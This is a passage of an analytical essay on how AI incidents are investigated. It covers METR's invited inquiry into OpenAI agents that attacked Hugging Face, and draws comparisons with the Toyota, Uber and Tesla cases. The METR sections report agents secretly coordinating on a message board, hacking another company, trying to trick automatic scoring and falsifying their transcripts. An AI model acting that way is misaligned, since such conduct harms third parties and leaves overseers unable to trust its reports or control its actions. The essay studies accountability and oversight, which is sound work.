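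The main federal AI bills do not address this problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The FRONTIER Act, since revised, is the least prescriptive. An independent investigation board is not among the bills' shared features.

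Evaluators inside a company could secure evidence within hours of an incident, but if they had passed the model that caused the harm, they would have a reason to play down what they missed. Making developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless might encourage more candour than the bar on using reports in court, because developers would have less to lose by admitting why a model failed. They could still gain by denying that their model was responsible.

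### Does AI resemble aviation closely enough?

A common objection to copying the NTSB is that aircraft carry standard recorders and come from a few large manufacturers, while AI systems have no standard logs and come from many developers.

The history of flight recorders weakens the first half of this objection, because investigations created much of the demand for standard recorders. When two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British engineers had no flight recorder to consult. They put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until metal fatigue split it open. The Comet crashes led David Warren, an Australian scientist, to propose a cockpit voice recorder. After an unexplained crash in 1960, Australia became the first country to require one.

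Boards can also determine a cause without recorders. The NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023) attributed a fatal collision off Puerto Rico to poor lookout on both vessels, although the cutter had no voyage recorder and crew members declined interviews. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* warns that even standard two-hour cockpit recorders can erase key evidence, as happened on the Alaska flight. In 2024 Congress required recorders that keep 25 hours.

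A complete agent log would be better than a flight recording in one respect, because an investigator can use it to rerun the model. AI lacks a rule on who must keep such a log, for how long and in what format. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a standard recorder for robots, which they called an "ethical black box". An incident board could recommend something similar for agents, but only a regulator or legislature could require it.

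The second half of the objection is partly right. A few companies develop the most capable models, and a board would soon know their systems well. But thousands of businesses build agents on those models, and anyone with enough computing power can modify an openly available one. The pharmacy's vendor might have three employees and no change log. The NTSB investigates accidents involving home-built aircraft, but even those need registration and a certificate to fly, while nobody has to register an AI agent.

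Speed may be a greater difficulty than recorders or makers. A Boeing 737 can fly for decades, so a repair recommended after 17 months still protects many passengers. OpenAI will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after only 16 months, and the Lake Erie investigation took 26 months. An AI board working at that pace would often explain the failures of models that nobody could use any more. Its findings about approval steps, surrounding software and training methods would stay useful longer, because companies carry these over from one model to the next. The board would also have to publish rerun counts as it obtained them, since by the final report the pharmacy might be using a different model with the same permission to cancel refills.

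## Outside investigators invited in by an AI company

An AI company can invite outsiders to investigate an incident without waiting for anyone to create an accident board. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Three researchers examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices, much as a court's expert panel might, but no judge had appointed them and they could not compel OpenAI to give them anything. OpenAI let them in voluntarily and did not have to make so much detail public, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out.

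### What METR asked for

The evaluator METR published a framework for such investigations on July 28, soon after OpenAI admitted the break-in. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. Independent researchers would lead the investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review those investigations in depth. The researchers would have to be selective, because METR had documented 44 such incidents in a May report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

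Besides the basic facts, METR wants an investigation to establish whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. This last question can matter as much as what actually happened, because other copies of the model may already be working elsewhere with wider permissions. Investigators should also look for the root cause and examine whether particular training runs strengthened the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

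To answer these questions, researchers would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use a language model to search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggested that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

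### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to a narrow inquiry the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, arrived on the evening of July 29 for two days. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

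The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms.

OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question, which is fair, though the answer could also shift some of the blame away from the model.

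| METR's framework | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that accounted for about 95% |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from July 7 to 13 and many with short gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
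| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs would work | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to trick the automatic scoring. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

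The agents' reasoning alone would have misled investigators about the scoring. The agents tried hard to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check. Transcripts show what an agent believed about its surroundings, but investigators need staff or documents to find out whether the agent was right.

The published detail also lets readers correct other accounts of the incident. Common Dreams, reporting on an opinion article in The Guardian, wrote that the agents had taken steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. In every case METR saw where an agent reasoned about altering its transcript, the purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. That is still deceptive, but it is weaker evidence that the agents were trying to escape human control than hiding from workers would be.

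OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26, the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR's assessment informed the company's analysis and that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew on METR's assessment and both reports relied on OpenAI's data.

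### Gaps in the evidence

The four extra days made a large difference. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for reconstructing the attack but contained little information about agents that stayed out of it. For the final visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. They did not discover how much effort agents had put into tampering with transcripts until the second-to-last day.

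They also tested whether the collection was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, METR concluded that agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

This is a good check because the board and the transcripts are separate records. If transcripts were missing for 5% of messages, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those messages more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If they were missing for only 1%, the sample would include none of those messages about 37% of the time, so a sample of this size can easily miss a small gap. In the pharmacy case, an expert could pick 100 of the agent's cancellations at random from the dispensing software and look for each one in the vendor's log. She would still have to look for the patient's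 own, because it might be among the missing runs.

Most of the transcripts that METR did have were missing a little of the agent's activity, so the investigators estimate they saw slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. It said agents had by then gained administrator permissions on the computers running the board, so they could have edited the messages before OpenAI copied them. METR considers this unlikely but could not rule it out. OpenAI also said the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. Accident boards reduce the risk of altered evidence by taking charge of the wreckage themselves.

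### Using AI to analyse the evidence

Three people could not have read all these transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If the average were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take that person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

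The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents often managed other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they often had to trust the analysis because the messages and reports on them were hard to interpret.

Some of the mistakes were simple. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Results could also depend on how strictly the AI analyst applied a definition. By the final count, at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier counts with looser criteria gave about 50%.

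Bias is harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

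METR noticed no lies from its AI analysts but was not confident that it would have caught them. It also worried that reading about agents colluding might encourage its own agents to collude. A human expert who had taken part in an accident could not credibly analyse the evidence about it. The same objection applies to METR's AI analysts, which were copies of the model that attacked Hugging Face, though not the same copies that carried out the attack.

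A model from another developer would at least have had no copies involved in the incident. Using two models would also help investigators estimate how many deceptive acts both had missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose model A found 80 deceptive acts and model B found 60, with 48 on both lists (the figures are invented). Model B found 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all deceptive acts, there were 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 in total. The two models together found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so they probably missed about 8.

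The estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find an act that A found than one that A missed. If both models tend to classify the same kind of behaviour as acceptable, they will miss the same acts and the true total will be higher than the estimate. People therefore still need to read a random sample of transcripts that neither model flagged.

METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both points seem right. An investigator who may later have to defend her findings should record which passages a person has read and which conclusions rest on an AI summary alone. Few incidents will produce this much evidence. In the pharmacy case, for example, a person could read the one transcript that matters and use AI to search for similar cancellations.

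### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that nobody should call the investigation independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to only seven questions, withheld the model responsible for most of the activity, and reserved the right to cut the report. It could also refuse to invite the same investigators again. Some critics thought METR should have publicly pulled out once it saw that agents had been coordinating before the period it could study in detail. Others were grateful for the report but wanted laws requiring companies to accept an investigation after a sufficiently serious incident.

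METR itself supplied much of the evidence for this criticism. In a footnote, the investigators write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators nevertheless stand by their substantive conclusions and credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data when asked. They answer complaints that the investigation did not explain why the agents behaved as they did by pointing to the agreed scope. Greenblatt (2026) likewise says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood's website, that the agreement put all other questions out of scope.

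OpenAI's cuts to the report probably did limited damage. The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

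The investigation's scope did more to protect OpenAI. The investigators could not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training from May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, though the company had disclosed both. A company can keep an unwelcome finding out of a report, without deleting anything, by not agreeing to have the question investigated.

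Some of the excluded questions concern OpenAI's staff rather than its models. According to METR's timeline, agents caused an outage on July 4 by overloading a system for distributing software. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, paused some tests, switched to a fresh copy of the system, and approved a restart on July 7. By July 8, agents were exchanging messages through the system again. To find out what staff knew when they approved the restart, and whether they should have waited, METR would have needed to examine OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation, both of which were out of scope. The report therefore establishes much of what the agents did and partly explains why, but it contains little about the human decisions that made the attack possible.

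Consent also affects which incidents outsiders get to examine. Suppose that bad decisions by managers were the main cause of 50 out of 100 serious incidents. If companies invited investigators into 10 of those 50 and into 40 of the others, the published reports would blame managers in only 20% of cases, even if every report were accurate. (These figures are invented too.)

The investigators' fear of deterring companies is reasonable, since a report that ends all future access could leave the public knowing less. But readers cannot tell which passages METR would have written differently without that fear. It would help if investigators kept a dated draft from before the company's review and let a neutral person compare it with the published report.

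There is some evidence that frank findings do not end an investigator's relationship with a company. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had since spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. METR needs the companies' permission but not their money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It had also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before OpenAI released it. An evaluator has some interest in how an incident reflects on its earlier work, although METR had no power to approve or block the model.

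### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR better terms in September 2026, after four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic says that the agreement initially lasts eight weeks, that the two can extend it, and that it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it judge whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

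Preparing for the investigation turned up the fourth incident, which the AI agents in Anthropic's first search had missed. An outsider's request for records can make a company check whether it has found them all.

Anthropic has also published the transcript of its most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Uninvited researchers can therefore compare the company's interpretation with what the model wrote and did. OpenAI's thirty quotations allow a much more limited comparison.

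METR does not appear to have published any results yet. In late November, when the first eight weeks were over or nearly over, METR's list of updates included no report on the four incidents. But the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so a report on the four incidents could exist elsewhere.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much the right to edit can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could cut material from their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But if a company uses a veto, the public may never learn that the review existed. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

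A later project examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could again remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

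Invited reviewers can therefore contradict their host in public. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to decide whether to believe METR or Anthropic. A protective order in a lawsuit also keeps evidence from the public, but the judge and the opposing party can still examine it.

### Agreeing the terms before an incident

A company that negotiates terms after an incident already knows roughly what investigators might find, so it has more opportunity to steer them than if it had agreed the terms in advance. A standing agreement could let the investigators choose the dates and questions, require the company to keep a working copy of every model involved, and leave disputes over redaction to a neutral lawyer. It could also guarantee investigators the right to say what they were not allowed to examine.

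OpenAI's decision to lock away its research model, even from its own researchers, shows why investigators need a copy of the model. The precaution was sensible because the model had just attacked another company. But it meant investigators could read the agents' explanations but not test them by resampling, a method that later overturned Anthropic's first account of its own incidents. Running the model in a secure room with no outside connections would have allowed such tests at much lower risk.

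Companies also have good reasons to keep some material on their own premises. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators working on the company's premises can examine a model without removing its weights.

Even a generous agreement binds only the people who sign it. If the pharmacy's vendor invited METR to investigate the cancelled refill, the patient's daughter would have no say in which questions METR investigated. The vendor might agree to an inquiry into the wording of the insurer's message but leave out whether its own staff had ever tested the agent on similar messages.

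## Accidents examined by more than one procedure

If the pharmacy's vendor kept its testing out of an invited investigation, a coroner or a court could still look into it. A few well-known accidents involving software have gone through more than one procedure, so we can compare each procedure's questions, evidence and findings.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls engine power, with sensors, a motor and software. Over the following years, thousands of drivers of Toyotas and other makes complained that their cars had accelerated unintentionally. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States because pedals could stick or get trapped by floor mats. Members of Congress asked whether the electronics were also a cause.

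| | NASA's study (2011) | National Academies panel (2012) | *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Could the electronic throttle cause unintended acceleration in ordinary use? | Had the regulator investigated soundly? | Was Toyota liable for one crash? |
| **Evidence** | Source code, designs, complaints, six owners' cars | Complaints, the regulator's analyses, NASA's report | Source code, tests on similar cars, the crash scene, witnesses |
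| **Finding** | The electronics were not a likely cause | The regulator was right to close its inquiry into them | Toyota was liable |
| **Time taken** | Ten months | Nearly two years | About five years from suit to verdict |
| **What became public** | The report, with much of the software appendix blacked out | The report | The verdict, testimony and experts' slides, but not the code |

#### What NASA looked for

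NASA's engineers worked for the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and their report describes "unrestricted access" to the system's design and source code. They began with 426,911 complaints that drivers of all makes of vehicle had sent the regulator over about a decade. Of these, 9,698 described unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them in Toyotas. The number rose with publicity, but not with the introduction of the electronic throttle.

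The team concentrated on the 2005 Camry and identified two ways its electronics might open the throttle wide without recording an error. In the first, two faults in the pedal sensors would together produce the same signals as a driver pressing the pedal. Single sensor faults would be far more common than that exact pair, and they would leave error codes and repair bills. Toyota's warranty records showed no such pattern, so NASA thought this explanation implausible.

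In the second, the software on the main processor would malfunction and a separate monitor chip would fail to notice. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code and found nothing that would cause this. It warned in its report that a lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results in February 2011, Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, said that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". He was less careful than NASA, which had said only that it had not found an electronic cause and did not think one likely.

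The National Academies panel then reviewed NHTSA's work and published *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). The panel noted that to prove a safety defect, NHTSA must show that substantial numbers of failures have occurred or are likely, and that they pose an unreasonable risk. It found that NHTSA was justified in closing its inquiry into the electronics. It also said that no practical amount of testing can guarantee faultless software, and that the Camry's code was hard to analyse automatically because all its tasks shared one large memory. The panel did not examine the code itself, so its agreement with NASA adds little evidence about whether the code was safe.

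Outsiders could not easily check NASA's work either. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has strongly criticised Toyota, complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult to find out how the investigators reached their conclusions. *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (Ellims, 2013) pointed out that NASA's engineers had read the code on Toyota's premises.

#### What the jury heard

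In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of the speed of her 2005 Camry while leaving a highway in Oklahoma. The car left a 150-foot skid mark from one rear tyre and a 25-foot mark from the other, crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her friend Barbara Schwarz died, and Bookout spent five months recovering. The lawsuit dates from 2008, according to the case number on the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013).

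The claimants' main software expert, Michael Barr, had led a team that spent about 18 months studying Toyota's code. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), they worked in a guarded room where nobody could bring paper in or out. Besides reading the code, the team ran parts of the software in a simulator and tested its theories on real Camrys, according to Barr's account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). It also read the monitor chip's code, which NASA had never received.

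The Camry's software ran 24 small programs, called tasks, that were all supposed to run continuously. The court called one of them "Task X"; it handled the driver's pedal commands and many of the safety checks. Barr explained in his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, that a single corrupted value in memory could stop Task X. Another task would then keep the throttle open, and the supervising software would not detect that Task X had stopped. In one test, a car in this state accelerated past 90 miles per hour, and no safety feature intervened for 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the safety feature acted only after the driver fully released the brake, which few people would do in an emergency.

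Barr could not say with certainty which defect had affected Bookout's car, because restarting the car would have erased the fault. He thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped, a conclusion he reached partly by elimination. The car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed, there was evidence that Bookout was braking, and nobody had found a trapped pedal or a mechanical fault.

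Toyota argued that the driver, Bookout, had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late, according to a news report quoted by Koopman (2014), who had also testified for the claimants. On October 24, 2013, the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded the claimants $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could consider punitive damages.

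#### Can both conclusions be right?

NASA considered a fleet of cars, while the jury considered one crash. Suppose, using invented figures, that of 1,000 sudden accelerations, 950 happen because a driver presses the wrong pedal and 50 because the software fails. The software is then an unlikely cause of any given case. But if long skid marks from braking appear in 2% of the wrong-pedal cases and 60% of the software cases, 19 wrong-pedal cases and 30 software cases have them. The software therefore probably caused a crash that left such marks (30/49, or 61%).

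The calculation works only if the software sometimes fails in this way, because otherwise all the crashes with skid marks have another cause. The jury therefore needed Barr's evidence about the code as well as the marks on the road. His tests showed what a Camry does after Task X stops, but his slides give no figure for how often the task stops in ordinary driving. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant thought Toyota's only answer would have been that the defects were not active in this crash.

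NASA and Barr do conflict on facts about the code that anyone with access could check:

- NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct corrupted values. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry lacked this protection, although Toyota had told NASA in an email that it was there.
- Toyota told NASA that the software used at most 41% of a critical area of memory called the stack. Barr calculated 94%, which left much less room before an overflow could corrupt other values.
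- NASA believed that the software kept duplicate copies of all its critical values. Barr found that some had none, including the value that set the throttle.

If Barr was right, part of NASA's reassurance depended on false information. LaHood's statement also contradicts Barr's conclusion that faults in the system were a cause of unintended acceleration. No neutral expert seems to have settled these points publicly, and neither did the verdict, because the jury did not have to say whether it accepted the theory about Task X.

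There was also no record of what the software had done. NASA noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could capture the state of the software before such an event, and that the 2005 Camry's crash recorder saved no data from before a crash. With the kind of log an AI agent's vendor might keep, an investigator could have checked whether Task X was running.

*Bookout* is also unrepresentative of the lawsuits against Toyota. In a post reproduced in Benjaminson (2014), Barr explains that each earlier case had predated his team's access to the code, had not blamed the software, or had ended in a settlement. After the verdict, Toyota began negotiating settlements in hundreds more cases. In 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation and admitted misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals, but that investigation did not establish whether the software was safe.

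### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if necessary. Within days, the local police chief suggested that the crash would have been hard to avoid in any kind of car.

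The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, with no predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then repeated changes between vehicle and unknown | Predicted that she was stationary or moving along the next lane |
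| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised that a collision was imminent, and began a one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had added the one-second pause to stop the car from braking for false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

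The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and was about 170 feet from her when it first classified her as a bicycle. A car braking hard from that speed needs roughly 75 feet to stop. The data show that the sensors detected her in time but the software did not respond.

The board published its final findings in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators badly, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine seems to be working. It attributed these failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight and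 noted that Herzberg had been impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors asked a narrower question. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her short letter gave almost no reasons, and it came eight months before the board's findings about the company's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her decision, since a company can manage safety badly without committing homicide, but the public can't tell how she would have weighed them.

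A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Police said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone. If they were right, Uber's instructions to its operators would have been an important part of the explanation. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, so no jury decided which account was true.

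Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms. At that point, nobody outside the investigation knew about the changing classifications or the one-second pause. The NTSB kept investigating after the settlement, and without its work the public might never have learned of either.

### A Tesla in Mountain View

Five days after the crash in Tempe, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. His Tesla Model X steered out of its lane into the space before a concrete barrier at a highway exit, accelerated from 62 to about 71 miles per hour and hit the barrier. Huang died. An earlier crash had flattened the barrier's shock absorber, and the state had not yet replaced it.

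The NTSB investigated for 23 months, using the car's data, Huang's phone and evidence that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. In February 2020, it found that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of its limitations, and that Huang had not responded because he was relying on Autopilot too much and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Phone records showed that the game was active during the journey, but not whether he was holding the phone when the car hit the barrier. The board also said that Tesla's monitoring of drivers was ineffective, and criticised California for leaving the barrier unrepaired.

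Huang's family sued Tesla and the state in 2019. The lawsuit was about who was responsible, and it let the family's lawyers question Tesla's staff under oath. In a 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the company had staged a 2016 video promoting its self-driving technology. The car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance, and drivers had taken over in practice runs. This testimony could have helped a jury decide whether Tesla had encouraged drivers like Huang to trust the system too much, though it did not explain why his car steered left.

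Tesla settled in April 2024, as the trial was about to begin, and the court sealed the amount. The board's explanation and some of the testimony remain public, but no judge or jury decided how much of the blame belonged to Tesla, Huang or the state. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury later divided the blame for another Autopilot crash between the driver and the company.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

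Several inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in are still under way. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, 2026. Reports from OpenAI and METR followed in August, but METR's agreed scope did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or staff decisions. Officials have since tried to compel more disclosure. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California served one on September 30.

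#### The Senate hearing

That same day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline for OpenAI's answers as October 1, which was the day after the hearing.

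Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify, according to Hawley. The senators instead heard from METR's president, Chris Painter (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and called the attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the tests and hide it. His testimony made METR's findings better known, but it relied on the same records and could not resolve the questions that OpenAI had kept out of METR's investigation.

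The law professor Paul Ohm urged the senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful. Victims could get compensation more easily because they would no longer need to prove carelessness, but courts could then have less reason to find out what staff knew.

#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

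No court has yet tested these allegations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disagrees about the cooperation. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

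The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have been hiding serious incidents, used a narrower definition in public, or not finished its reviews. A court could require OpenAI to produce the records that would show which explanation is correct.

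| Open question | What outsiders have | What a court might order OpenAI to provide |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff know before the attack? | METR's timeline of an outage on July 4 and a restart three days later | Internal messages, and sworn testimony from whoever approved the restart |
| How often did agents escape control? | Two totals, 27 and more than 80 | A record of each incident and the definition behind each total |
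| What happened before and after the attack? | Transcripts that come almost entirely from July 7 to 13 | Transcripts from May onwards and from after July 13 |
| Why did the research model attack? | Its written reasoning | Supervised reruns by an expert, under a protective order |

The last row is the least certain, because California would still have to ask for the right records and persuade a judge that it needed them. OpenAI could claim legal privilege over any internal inquiry its lawyers directed, and might object strongly to reruns of a model it has locked away.

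The claims before the court will also limit what it investigates. California alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is a harm to rights that the whole community shares. To decide those claims, a judge needs to know what OpenAI promised, what it knew and how it ran its tests, but might never need to know whether the agents attacked to learn about the scoring or to steal answers. The lawsuit could then complement METR's work on the agents by revealing the human decisions that METR could not examine.

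A judge would probably decide the case, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that parties have no right to a jury in suits under the state's unfair competition law. Either party could ask the judge to explain the decision in writing, which would make the findings more useful to other companies than a verdict like the one in *Bookout*.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money the company obtained improperly, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but its orders and any forced disclosure would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

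The parties could also settle. In a separate lawsuit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law on computer access. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit", according to Liu. The group is seeking an order against further unauthorised access rather than damages, so a payment alone would not give it what it asked for. Even so, both suits could end with OpenAI promising to improve its safeguards without explaining why the old ones failed.

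### Access, timing and settlements

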